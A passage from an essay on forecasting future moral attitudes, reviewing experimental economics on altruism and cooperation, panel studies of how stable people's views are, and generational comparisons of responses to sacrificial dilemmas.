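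The "nearest fit" selfish students are just as easy to misdescribe. Under their formula, they keep 95% of their tokens when a token is worth the same to both people, and more than 99% when it is worth three times as much to themselves. A researcher who saw only the second case would take them for complete egoists. But when a token is worth three times as much to the stranger, they pass 23% of their tokens, which leaves the stranger with about 28 points and themselves with about 31.

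Some people also dislike seeing others do much better than themselves. In their last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed how tokens were divided between each of 34 students and a stranger, but let the student lower the value of every token, which reduced both people's earnings. Eight students did this at least once, mostly when the stranger was due to get far more than they were, though only one ever reduced the value to zero. Still, this means that a person's concern for others can be negative, which any scale running from selfish to altruistic leaves out.

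### A broader sample of Americans

Economics students are an odd group to use for generalizing about self-interest. In *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016) ran a similar experiment online with 1,002 American adults aged 19 to 91. Each participant made 50 decisions at randomly drawn prices, and the recipient was another member of the same national survey panel. Each token was worth 50 cents.

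Few people fitted a simple type. Some 8.1% behaved selfishly, defined as keeping more than 95% of the payoffs on average, and 8.5% equalized payoffs whatever the price. Two of the 1,002 people maximized the total. The design probably explains part of the contrast with the students, since 50 random budgets give people many more chances to depart from a rule than eight budgets in round numbers.

When Fisman and colleagues fitted the same formula to each person, 30.6% were "fair-minded", meaning that their weight on themselves was between 0.45 and 0.55. Another 16.0% were selfish, with a weight above 0.95. Most of the remaining 53% or so favoured themselves without ignoring the stranger. A fair-minded person isn't necessarily a utilitarian, because someone can count both people equally and still prefer equal payoffs to a larger total. In the whole sample, 58.4% cared more about equality than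 about the total.

Richer and better-educated participants tended to be less fair-minded. Because the rich control more resources, a forecast weighted by influence should predict less giving to strangers than one that counts everyone equally. The correction looks small, since age, income, education and the other background characteristics together explained only 4.1% of the differences in how much weight people put on themselves. Income may also change people. *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016* (Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants whose household income had risen became more self-interested.

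How much people valued equality relative to total payoffs predicted some of their behaviour outside the experiment. People who cared more about equality were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012, and in an earlier study by members of the same team, Yale law students who cared more about equality were more likely to take jobs in the non-profit sector. But the weight people put on themselves, which is the measure needed for the forecast, predicted neither their vote nor their party.

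### Observers and small stakes

Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23% when a token was worth the same to both people. Two other teams used a "double-blind" procedure, in which even the experimenter can't tell who gave what, and average giving was only 9.2% in one study and 15% in the other. When Bohnet and Frey let dictators see the recipient and learn a little about them, average giving rose to 52%. Small changes in what people know about each other can thus change average giving by 40 percentage points or more.

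The available options also affect how much people give. Dictators normally choose how much to give, so the least generous option is to give nothing. Some studies also let them take money from the recipient. Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of adding this option. FORRT's *Dictator games* records that Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed the meta-analysis and found a large and significant effect, though its other results held up. If people give less when they can also take, some of their apparent generosity in the standard game came from not wanting to choose the least generous option.

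The stakes were also small. Students in Andreoni and Miller's first four sessions took home $9.60 on average. Someone who gives away $2 to feel decent might not give away $20,000, and experiments at this scale can't show whether they would.

Defenders of the games reply that giving fell under double-blind conditions but didn't disappear. They add that a wish to impress the experimenter could explain why people give something, but less easily explains why their choices follow a consistent pattern as the price of giving changes. Andreoni and Miller's types also predicted behaviour fairly well in a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. The fitted types implied that between 6.25% and 22.4% of choices would be cooperative, and an earlier experiment by the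 same two economists had found 20%.

Other people also normally know what one does with one's money, so the ordinary dictator game may be closer to everyday life than the double-blind version. This reply is stronger for predicting responses to next year's charity appeals than for predicting the long-run future, because someone who controlled enormous resources and answered to nobody might behave more like the dictators in the double-blind version, whom no one could identify.

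### Giving records and differences between countries

Records of charitable giving avoid the problem of small stakes. Giving USA, an annual estimate of American philanthropy, has put total giving at roughly 2% of national output for about half a century. This is far below the 28% that dictators give away in experiments, but dictators are dividing a windfall with a single recipient and have nothing else to decide, whereas households are spending money they earned, after paying taxes that already help strangers.

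A forecaster has reason to prefer the giving record to a survey, because it counts dollars rather than people and so is already weighted by resources. A billionaire who gives away a tenth of their income affects it far more than a nurse who does the same. But it is a poor measure of impartial concern, because it counts gifts to the donor's own church or old university in full and leaves out unpaid time spent helping a neighbour. A steady 2% could also come from the same donors every year or from a changing set of them.

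The giving record is still some of the better evidence that self-regarding spending is stable in the aggregate. Real income per person in the United States more than doubled over the period, but the share given away hardly changed. This is some evidence against the idea that self-regarding wants are satisfied as people get richer.

The Global Preferences Survey (Falk and colleagues, 2018) is the largest source on differences between countries, covering about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Respondents reported how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much of an unexpected windfall they would donate. Answers varied between countries, but much more within them. The donations were hypothetical, so the answers have some of the weaknesses of the moral surveys, and a single round of questions can't show a trend.

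It isn't clear whether economic development makes people more or less generous, so evidence could support forecasts in either direction. Engel found that people in less developed countries gave more in dictator games. But *Social preferences across different populations* reports that other research found higher offers where people were more involved in markets, and market involvement usually goes with development.

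### Public goods games

Economists also use public goods games to study whether people contribute to something that benefits everyone, as when they pay taxes or cut pollution. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each, and every token put in a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player who contributes a token gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But each contributed token produces 1.6 tokens for the group, so the group does best if everyone contributes everything. Each person then ends up with 32 tokens. If one person contributes nothing and the rest contribute everything, that person ends up with 44 and the others with 24.

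In 2001, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked players how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. About half were "conditional cooperators", who gave more when others gave more. About a third were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Thöni and Volk's *Conditional cooperation* (2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and tightened the definitions of the types. The pattern largely held. Conditional cooperation was the most common type, free riding was frequent, and very few people contributed a lot regardless of what others did. The share of conditional cooperators depends on how strict the definition is. Fallucchi and colleagues singled out people who match others' contributions almost one for one, and put 38.8% in that group.

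Few players contribute unconditionally, which is evidence against widespread utilitarianism. A player who wanted the largest total would contribute everything even in a group of free riders, because each token contributed adds 1.6 to the group's total and each token kept adds only 1.

Conditional cooperation also makes behaviour hard to forecast from preferences. Suppose 60% of an invented population contribute whatever they expect the average to be, and 40% contribute nothing. If everyone starts out expecting an average of 10 tokens, the actual average is 6. If they then expect each round's average to match the last, it falls to 3.6 and then to about 2.2, though nobody's preferences have changed. A law or custom that kept the free riders contributing could hold the average at 10 with the same people. Two societies with identical preferences can therefore have very different levels of cooperation,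 and a survey that measured only preferences would not show the difference.

### Cooperation in American experiments since 1956

Researchers have run games like these for decades, so it is possible to look for a trend. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) combined 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017 and examined how cooperation varied with the year of the experiment. The studies used prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and resource dilemmas, in which people draw on a common stock. They had more than 63,000 participants, according to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* (2022).

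Discover Magazine's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* reports that the cooperation rate among Americans rose slightly, from 0.38 in 1956 to 0.46 in 2017, after controlling for other variables. That is an increase of 8 percentage points, or about 21% of the starting level. Someone in 1956 could have correctly predicted that Americans would still cooperate less than half the time in 2017, but a prediction that the rate would stay at 38% would have been 8 points too low.

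The participants were mainly college students, and the kinds of people who go to college changed a great deal over those decades. If groups that cooperate more became a larger share of students, the cooperation rate could have risen without any group becoming more cooperative. According to Such Science, the researchers reply that earlier studies have not found that cooperation varies by gender or ethnicity in the United States.

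Simple arithmetic also supports their case. The effect of a changing mix is the change in a group's share of the sample multiplied by how much more often that group cooperates. If a group's share grew by 40 percentage points, its members would have to cooperate 20 points more often than everyone else to account for the whole 8-point rise (0.4 × 20 = 8). Differences that large look unlikely. Fisman and colleagues found that African American and Hispanic participants, and those without a high-school diploma, put more weight on the stranger, but the average weight on oneself was between 0.60 and 0.71 in every group they compared. They used a different game with different people, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that a changing mix could explain some of the increase and probably not all of it.

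Changes in the experiments themselves are harder to rule out. Researchers can control for features that the original papers reported, such as group size, but not for unreported ones, such as a friendlier script.

Even a real increase in cooperation might not be an increase in altruism, because people also cooperate when they expect others to do the same. Here the evidence is odd. Yuan and colleagues note that Americans' beliefs about other people's willingness to cooperate have declined over time. If so, conditional cooperators should have become less cooperative, and rising trust can't be the explanation. The researchers found that cooperation rose along with urbanization, wealth, inequality and the share of people living alone. One of them, Paul Van Lange, suggests that life in anonymous cities may gradually teach people to extend cooperation from friends to strangers. Many things rose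 in America over those 61 years, however, so the correlations are weak evidence for any one cause. (Students' self-reported empathy is a separate measure and need not follow the same path.)

A companion study of China found a larger change in less time. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, combined 254 studies from 1999 to 2019 with 29,249 participants, whose average ages ranged from 18 to 28. Silicon Canals reports a 36% increase in cooperation. The researchers think the growth of higher education is among the social changes that may help explain it. Education could make people more cooperative, or different people could now be becoming students and so taking part in experiments.

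Together, the two studies are good evidence that behaviour toward strangers can change, but they give little support to a forecast of steady improvement. If cooperation kept rising at the American rate of about 0.13 percentage points a year, it would pass 50% around 2050, but the data don't show that the trend will continue until then.

### When a small altruistic share matters

The experiments support the claim that humans are mostly self-regarding, but it doesn't follow that altruism will hardly affect the future. A person who keeps 95% of their resources still gives 5% to others, and many people in these studies gave more than that.

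The influence formula used earlier counts a view as either held or not held, so it misses this. To include partial altruism, let gₖ be the fraction of its resources that group k spends on others:

G = Σ wₖ × gₖ

If people who give nothing hold 16% of resources and people who give 5% hold the other 84%, then G = 0.84 × 5% = 4.2%. G would be the same in a society where complete altruists held 4.2% of resources and everyone else gave nothing. If a survey asked people whether they were altruists, almost no one in the first society would say yes, even though both societies give away the same share of their resources.

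The good done per unit given can matter more than the amount given. Suppose a unit spent on helping others does 100 times as much good as a unit spent on oneself. This multiplier is invented, but large ones are plausible where donors are much richer than recipients. If people give 5% of their resources, their gifts produce 5 ÷ (5 + 0.95) = 84% of all the good done. If they give 2%, and only a tenth of that does 100 times as much good, that 0.2% of resources still produces about 17% of the good. The calculation assumes that self-regarding spending does no harm. If it does, as a utilitarian would say of buying factory-farmed meat, the harm from the other 95% could exceed the good done by the 5%.

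Some decisions can't be divided in this way. A person can give away 5% of their money, but they can't cast 5% of a vote. If people always follow their stronger motive in all-or-nothing choices, the weaker one may never have any effect. The outcome then depends on how much a person must give up to help others. Andreoni and Miller's nearly selfish students passed 5% of their tokens when the stranger gained only what they lost, and 23% when the stranger gained three times as much. If future people can help others by giving up very little relative to what they have, the same preferences could produce much more altruism than they do today.

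## Studies that follow the same people over years

A single survey cannot show whether people keep their moral views as they age. For example, a survey might find that 50% of people in their twenties and 30% of people in their seventies say it is wrong to eat meat. If adults mostly keep their views, about half of all people in their seventies will think so in fifty years. If people instead come to accept meat as they grow older, future seventy-year-olds will answer much like today's, and the overall share may not rise at all. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a panel, which is a study that puts the same questions to the same people several times.

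### Updating and settling

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) turned the active-updating and settled-dispositions models into equations they could test on panel data. Let yₜ be a person's answer in survey wave t, and let vₜ be whatever moved the answer on that occasion, such as a news story, a conversation or a misread question.

Active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

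Settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

In the active updating model, people start from their last answer, so anything that moves them also affects their later answers. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency U from before the study began, and the effect of anything that moves them wears off. Neither model limits the size of v, so even someone with a settled disposition can give very different answers from one wave to the next, as long as the answers scatter around the same point.

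Two waves are not enough to tell the models apart. For example, a hypothetical respondent might rate her agreement that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need as 2 out of 7 in 2006 and 6 in 2008. She may have changed her mind for good, or she may have a settled view of about 4 and have answered too low the first time and too high the second. For 2010, active updating predicts a 6, because under that model her latest answer contains all the useful information about her. Settled dispositions predicts a 4, the average of her two answers, because under that model both are equally good evidence of U.

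Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one regression:

E(y₃) = α + φβ × y₂ + (1 − φ)β × y₁

The number φ (phi) is the share of the weight that goes to the second answer. It should be ½ if everyone is settled and should approach 1 if everyone updates and the survey measures their views perfectly. The number β (beta) measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. If people answer at random, β is 0 and the best guess for everyone's third answer is the sample average.

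| | Weight on 2008 | Weight on 2006 | Prediction for 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active updating (φ = 1) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Settled dispositions (φ = ½) | ½ | ½ | 4 |
| In between (φ = 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The table assumes that β is 1 and α is 0. If β were 0.8 and the sample average were 3.5 in every wave, the last prediction would fall from 4.4 to about 4.2, because less consistent answers move the prediction toward the average.

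### Four years of the General Social Survey

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, included three overlapping panels between 2006 and 2014, each surveyed three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey ran their regression on 183 of its items, covering politics, religion, sex, race, abortion, free speech and social habits. They found no evidence of updating for 75 items, about 40%. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

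One of their examples shows how little lasting change this can mean. Of 2,259 people who said three times whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 changed their answer between the first and second waves. If all the changes were temporary, about half of the 257 should have kept the new answer in the third wave by chance. 147 did, 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey take this as evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. The true number is probably about twice that. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer, and half of the others kept it by chance, 37 people changed for good (37 + ½ × 220 = 147). That is still only 1.6% of the sample, and this item has a higher φ than three quarters of the other items. Over twenty years, though, changes at that rate could add up to about 16% of people.

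Random error also makes slow change hard to detect, because it pushes φ toward ½, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. In a hypothetical population where nobody has settled views and everyone drifts a little, people's true views might correlate at 0.95 from one wave to the next. If 30% of the variation in their answers is noise, the regression gives a φ of about 0.56, similar to many of the real items. Yet over twenty years, the correlation between people's earlier and later true views would drop to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The regression is therefore good evidence against frequent, large and lasting changes of mind, but much weaker evidence against drift.

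Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the test with a different method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They analysed the same 183 items separately in each panel, which gave 536 sets of data that they describe as more than 500 questions. They checked how well each model reproduced the averages, spread and correlations in all three waves, rather than only how well it predicted the third answer. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

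The second study used the same respondents, so it doesn't independently confirm the first, and splitting them into three panels makes rare changes harder to detect. It does help with another weakness of the first study. If every respondent had moved one point in the same direction, the regression would have absorbed the shift into α and left φ at ½. In the second study, a version of the settled model that also keeps the average fixed fitted 83% of the data sets acceptably.

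The results favoured updating in all three panels for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. Gun ownership is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it. For another 58 items, the results favoured updating in one panel and settled dispositions in another, so a forecaster shouldn't rely too heavily on how any one item was classified.

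### Longer panels and life events

Four years may be too short to detect lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) analysed 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found strong support for lasting change in adulthood, although the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

Lersch's panels ran for 3 to 36 years. Lersch fitted a straight line to each person's answers, which can detect a drift that noise would hide in a short panel. This straight-line model did best on 297 of the 428 measures, the settled dispositions model on 112, and the active updating model on none. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), who discuss these results in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, report that people moved on average by only about 0.07 standard deviations in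 ten years.

Whether that is negligible depends on the forecast. Suppose scores on some measure follow a bell curve and 4% of people lie above the cut-off for "utilitarian". If everyone moved 0.07 standard deviations toward the cut-off, the share would rise to 4.6%. After fifty years at the same rate, it would be about 8%. In practice, people move in different directions and much of the movement cancels out, but small shifts in an average matter most for views that few people hold.

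Earlier studies had reported that people's views change after major life events, and Lersch's explanation of the drift relies on such events. But according to Edelmann and colleagues, Lersch did not measure the events directly. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) did measure them, using panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The events were marrying, having a first child, losing a spouse through divorce or death, starting work, becoming unemployed and retiring. The study compared people who had gone through each event with similar people who had not, or not yet, done so. Across 40 measures of political views, the median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

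Some of these effects are probably real, since 43 of the 240 estimates were statistically significant and chance alone would produce about 12. Starting work had the largest effect, shifting views on immigration by 0.08 to 0.10. But most life events seem to leave most political views unchanged. Moral views might be more responsive. Edelmann and colleagues cite work by Broćić and Miles on moral relativism, in which the largest effect came from completing a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences. Completing one shifted relativism by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with having no college degree.

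### How much of the difference is change

Kiley and Vaisey are both among the co-authors of the Edelmann paper, which argues that the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Each had counted how many items showed any lasting change, and the count depends on sample size, the length of the panel and what the researcher counts as change. The paper measures the amount instead. It splits the variation in people's answers into stable differences between people (D), each person's steady movement during the panel (C), and a remainder of noise and passing moods. The main measure is

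ω = C ÷ (C + D)

On a typical item, D might be 63% of the variation, C 6% and the remainder 31%, so ω is 6 ÷ 69, or about 9%. This means that about 9% of the systematic variation (D plus C) comes from people changing their attitudes during the study, while the rest was there already. It doesn't mean that 9% of people changed.

Across 609 items from seven panels, the median ω was 9.4%, and the highest was 26%. The items that changed most were about things that had themselves changed, such as people's finances or government leaders. Questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties had some of the lowest ω values.

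This largely reconciles the earlier results, since change can be detectable on most items and still explain little of why people differ. It doesn't show how far ahead one can project. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped the last wave from each person's record, ω usually fell, so a longer period brings more change. The measure also doesn't show when the stable differences arose, since a 60-year-old who joined a panel with firm opinions may have formed them at 15 or at 50.

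On more than 80% of the General Social Survey items, change accounted for less of the systematic variation among college graduates than among other people, though the gap was usually under two percentage points. If graduates hold more than their share of money and power, the most influential views may be slightly more stable than those of the population as a whole.

### Asking the same moral question a week later

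Most of these items concern politics, religion or family life. Sacrificial dilemmas are closer to utilitarianism, but researchers have mostly retested people on them after days rather than years.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, one death would save five people, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the agent should go ahead. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the stories harder to recognize.

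The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points on a scale whose ends are 6 points apart. More than half of the participants (54%) reversed themselves on at least one dilemma. The footbridge dilemma was among the steadier ones, with 10% reversing, compared with 20% in a dilemma called "Gas".

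Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round a week later to test whether people had changed their ratings for good reasons after thinking the cases over. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again, which suggests that many of the changes didn't last. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about a dilemma had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. The changes look more like fluctuations around a settled view than like revisions of it, although two weeks is too short to test for slow drift.

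*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, tested how consistently 122 adults gave utilitarian answers across two sessions. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, the sessions were at least 8 days apart, participants answered yes or no to five dilemmas, and the correlation was again 0.66. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two studies used different measures. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five dilemmas, which should be steadier than a single answer because some of the noise cancels out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated ratings of one dilemma at a time, on a finer scale.

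Both studies suggest that differences between people last at least a week or two, but a single session is still a poor basis for labelling anyone a utilitarian. People's responses to general moral statements do not seem much steadier than their responses to dilemmas. In two studies of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about things like fairness, loyalty and purity, retest correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.82.

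### Why totals can be steadier than people

In *Aggregate Stability and Individual-Level Flux in Mass Belief Systems* (1985), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart described a puzzle about surveys of political values. The totals barely moved over the years, even though many individuals gave different answers each time.

Random error can produce this pattern without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people in an invented population of 1,000 are utilitarians, nobody's view ever changes, and everyone has a 10% chance of ticking the wrong box in any survey. On average, the results would be:

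| | 100 utilitarians | 900 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick "utilitarian" in the first survey | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Tick "utilitarian" in both surveys | 81 | 9 | 90 |

Half of the 180 apparent utilitarians in the first survey seem to abandon the view by the second, and another 90 people seem to adopt it. Both surveys therefore put the share of utilitarians at 18%, although the true share is 10%. The 900 non-utilitarians make more mistakes in their answers than the 100 utilitarians simply because there are more of them, so random error makes a rare view look more common than it is.

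Random error also hides part of a trend. If the number of utilitarians doubled to 200, the surveys would correctly identify 180 of them and misclassify 80 other people as utilitarians. The measured total would rise from 180 to 260, an increase of only 44%. Random error can therefore make totals look more stable than they are, even though it makes individuals look less stable.

For individuals, short retests offer a rough correction for random variation in answers. If answers to a dilemma correlate at 0.66 after a week, and nobody's underlying view changes in that week, then 0.66 is about the highest correlation to expect after any longer period. A correlation of 0.60 after ten years would then imply that underlying views correlate at 0.60 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.91.

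Inglehart's puzzle may also arise because, as the political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964, many people have no real opinion on many political questions and make up an answer on the spot. If everyone answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, the share saying yes would stay near 50% without reflecting anyone's values. Asking the same people again can rule this out, because random answers would not correlate from one survey to the next. Answers to the dilemmas clearly do correlate. Answers to the General Social Survey's questions about racial stereotypes correlate only weakly, and Kiley and Vaisey doubt that those questions are worth asking repeatedly.

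### Which moral views are settled enough to project

Views on gender roles and on free speech for unpopular groups are among the safest to project from today's young adults. In Vaisey and Kiley's analysis, 89% of the data sets on gender and 86% of those on civil liberties favoured settled dispositions. Views on abortion are also fairly safe to project when researchers combine several questions into a scale. However, the questions about abortion after rape or because of poverty showed some updating, as did those about premarital and teenage sex.

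Other views settle a little later. Kiley and Vaisey found that younger adults updated their views on whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die and whether most people can be trusted, but found no updating after age 30. A forecaster should therefore start from the views of people in their thirties on these questions, rather than those of 20-year-olds.

All six items on gay rights showed updating, at a time when national politicians were changing their positions and the issue was constantly in the news. A forecast based only on generational replacement would have missed the adults who changed their minds. Support for legalizing marijuana also rose a great deal, but Kiley and Vaisey found little updating there and attribute the recent change mainly to generational replacement. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted which issue would follow which path. Attitudes described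 as "settled" were therefore settled under the conditions of the study. If leaders start taking sides on a moral question that few people argue about today, adults could change their minds about it, as they did about gay rights.

Instrumental harm is a weaker candidate. People's answers to sacrificial dilemmas are consistent enough over two weeks to reflect something real, and philosophers who took both PhilPapers surveys, eleven years apart, changed little on net. The next section covers Hannikainen and colleagues' eight-year panel alongside the generational comparisons. There is even less evidence on impartial beneficence, because the General Social Survey doesn't include the Oxford scale and both retest studies used only sacrificial dilemmas. Anyone who projects today's level of concern for strangers into the future is assuming that it lasts as well as views on gender or free speech do.

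## Comparisons between generations

Panel studies can only follow people who are already alive, but long-run forecasts are mostly about people who don't exist yet. Panels also miss cohort replacement, the process by which younger generations replace older ones in a population. Researchers therefore compare generations to see whether their moral views differ.

### How fast replacement works

Take an invented population of 1,000 adults in which 20 people (2%) die each year and 20 others come of age. Suppose 30% of those who die approve of sacrificing one person to save five, compared with 50% of those who come of age. The population loses 6 supporters a year and gains 10, so support rises by 4 people in 1,000:

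yearly change = 2% × (50% − 30%) = 0.4 percentage points

How far support eventually rises depends on the views of people who are still children or not yet born. Suppose adult life lasts fifty years and support falls evenly with age, from 50% among the youngest adults to 30% among the oldest, averaging 40%. If everyone who comes of age from now on resembles today's youngest adults, the gap between new adults and those dying gradually closes, and support levels off at 50% after fifty years. If each year's new adults are instead 0.4 points more supportive than the previous year's, the gap stays at 20 points and support reaches 60% after fifty years. The present age gap accounts for only half of that rise from 40% to 60%.

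Replacement is also too slow to explain some changes in attitudes. If 2% of the population is replaced each year, replacement can change support by at most 2 points a year, even if every entrant approves and nobody who died did. The General Social Survey put American support for same-sex marriage at about 11% in 1988 and 68% in 2018, a rise of 1.9 points a year. Replacement alone could have caused this only if support had been 95 points higher among entrants than among the people who died. The gap was much smaller, so many adults must have changed their minds.

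### Telling age, period and cohort effects apart

The replacement calculation assumes that young people keep their views as they age. To test this, a researcher would like to estimate the effects of age, period and cohort separately:

support = constant + α × age + π × survey year + γ × birth year

Here α, π and γ are the changes in support for each additional year of age, survey year and birth year. The trouble is that age equals survey year minus birth year. Add any number k to α, subtract k from π and add k to γ. Each person's predicted support changes by

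k × (age − survey year + birth year) = k × 0 = 0

So different explanations can fit the data equally well. In the invented population, each birth year may be 0.4 points more supportive than the one before, with age and period having no effect. Setting k to −0.4 gives another explanation, in which generations don't differ. Instead, aging lowers each person's support by 0.4 points a year, while changing times raise everyone's support by 0.4 points a year.

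| Age | Survey year | Birth year | Support if only cohorts differ | Support if age and period effects offset each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2000 | 1982 | 50% | 50% |
| 68 | 2000 | 1932 | 30% | 30% |
| 28 | 2010 | 1982 | 50% | 50% |
| 18 | 2010 | 1992 | 54% | 54% |
| 68 | 2010 | 1942 | 34% | 34% |

A million more respondents would not settle the matter, because the two explanations agree about every one of them.

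Both explanations imply a rise of 0.4 points a year if past trends continue, but their forecasts differ if the cause of the change stops. Under the cohort explanation, if new cohorts no longer differ from today's youngest adults, support still rises by another 10 points as older people die. Under the other explanation, if the times stop changing now, support stays at 40%.

To get further, researchers have to add an assumption. One option is to group birth years into broad generations. Mockaitis et al. (2025) used representative samples collected over ten years to compare four "political generations", which they named Stalin, Soviet, late-Soviet and Independent EU. People in the same generation can differ in age in the same year, so age and survey year no longer determine the generation exactly. But this assumes that everyone in a generation is alike, and moving a boundary by a few years can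 change the result.

A researcher can also assume that one effect is zero, or at least that it does not run in a particular direction. In the invented population, suppose ageing never makes people more willing to sacrifice others and later generations are never less willing than earlier ones. The cohort effect must then lie between 0 and 0.4 points per birth year. This range is less precise than a single estimate, but the reader can see which assumptions produced it.

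Another approach is to measure the mechanism through which age is thought to affect attitudes, such as declining memory. People of the same age differ in memory, so it can't be calculated from survey year and birth year the way age can. The approach works only if the researcher has identified the right mechanism and that mechanism doesn't differ between generations for other reasons.

### Sacrificial dilemmas across generations

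In *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018) used three study designs to examine responses to sacrificial dilemmas. They had reason to expect a change because Americans had become less religious in recent decades and earlier studies had reported a decline in empathic concern.

| Design | Who the researchers compared | Result | Effects it combines |
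|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-section | People of different ages | Older people gave fewer utilitarian answers | Age minus cohort |
| Panel | The same people, eight years apart | No overall change | Age plus period |
| Time-lag | An earlier sample and a more recent one of matching age | The recent sample was more willing to sacrifice | Period plus cohort |

Researchers who followed a panel for eight years concluded that younger cohorts increasingly accept utilitarian sacrifice. If ageing explained why older people were less willing to accept it, the panel members should have become less willing over that time, but on average they didn't.

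The three results are not as independent as they look. If the effects are steady and the samples comparable, the time-lag difference equals the panel change minus the cross-sectional one:

(age + period) − (age − cohort) = period + cohort

Because older people were less willing and the panel's answers hadn't changed, the recent sample could be expected to be more willing. The time-lag study is still a useful check on the panel, whose members may have remembered their earlier answers or dropped out for reasons connected to their views. But it can't rule out that ageing made people less willing over those eight years while changes in society made them more willing by the same amount.

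The cohort explanation is still more likely, because it requires only one effect, while the alternative requires age and period effects that happen to cancel out. If both effects were large, they would have to cancel out on one survey item after another. The cohort explanation also fits the evidence that people have settled dispositions on other moral questions.

The Irish Times' *Would you kill one person to save five?* quotes Hannikainen and colleagues as writing that the shift starts with people born in about the 1960s and speeds up among those born after 1990. Age, period and cohort effects can produce identical steady trends, but a change in speed can sometimes help to tell them apart if a researcher has surveys from several years. In any single survey before 2018, everyone born after 1990 was under 28, so the acceleration could be due to their youth.

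The same article suggests that approval of pushing a man off a footbridge has risen from about 10% in early surveys to 51% on the Moral Machine website. That comparison exaggerates the change. Over twenty years, the rise would be about 2 points a year. Generational replacement could produce that only if everyone entering the population approved and nobody who died did. The website's visitors were also unusually young and male, so much of the difference probably comes from who answered.

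All three studies concern instrumental harm, and greater acceptance of it would not by itself make many more people utilitarians. In the earlier hypothetical population, 30% accepted instrumental harm, but only 10.5% accepted impartial beneficence as well. If acceptance of harm rose to 40% and nothing else changed, the share accepting both would rise to 14%, because most of the people who came to accept harm would not also accept impartial beneficence.

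### Whether people become less utilitarian as they age

Other psychologists attribute the age gap to changes people go through as they grow older. If they are right, today's young people will become somewhat more like today's old people as they age, unless something else offsets the change.

McNair, Okan and colleagues (2018), in *Age Differences in Moral Judgment*, gave 26 deadly dilemmas to 152 Americans aged 18–25 and 150 aged 55–81. The older group said they would make fewer of the sacrifices and rated them as less acceptable. The difference was moderate, with age group accounting for about 6% of the variation in the number of sacrifices people would make, after setting aside variation due to education, ethnicity and politics. The older participants also felt worse while deciding. In a statistical model, these feelings accounted for about 0.8 fewer sacrifices out of 26.

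A second experiment, with 286 people, used eight dilemmas, half of which involved losing money, belongings, dignity or health rather than a life. Older people again said they would intervene less often, but their ratings of how acceptable the actions were did not differ significantly from younger people's. Negative feelings accounted for part of the gap, and so did "moral idealism", which the researchers measured with statements such as "If an action could harm an innocent other, then it should not be done". Agreeing with that statement is already close to rejecting the sacrifice, so moral idealism explains little about why older people reject it.

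These mechanisms also don't show whether age or cohort explains the difference. People who grew up with stricter rules about harming others might feel worse about a sacrifice at any age. McNair and colleagues accept that their results could reflect a generational difference, and cite Hannikainen and colleagues as a reason to think so. To attribute the difference to age, a researcher would need to show that the same people feel worse about such decisions as they get older.

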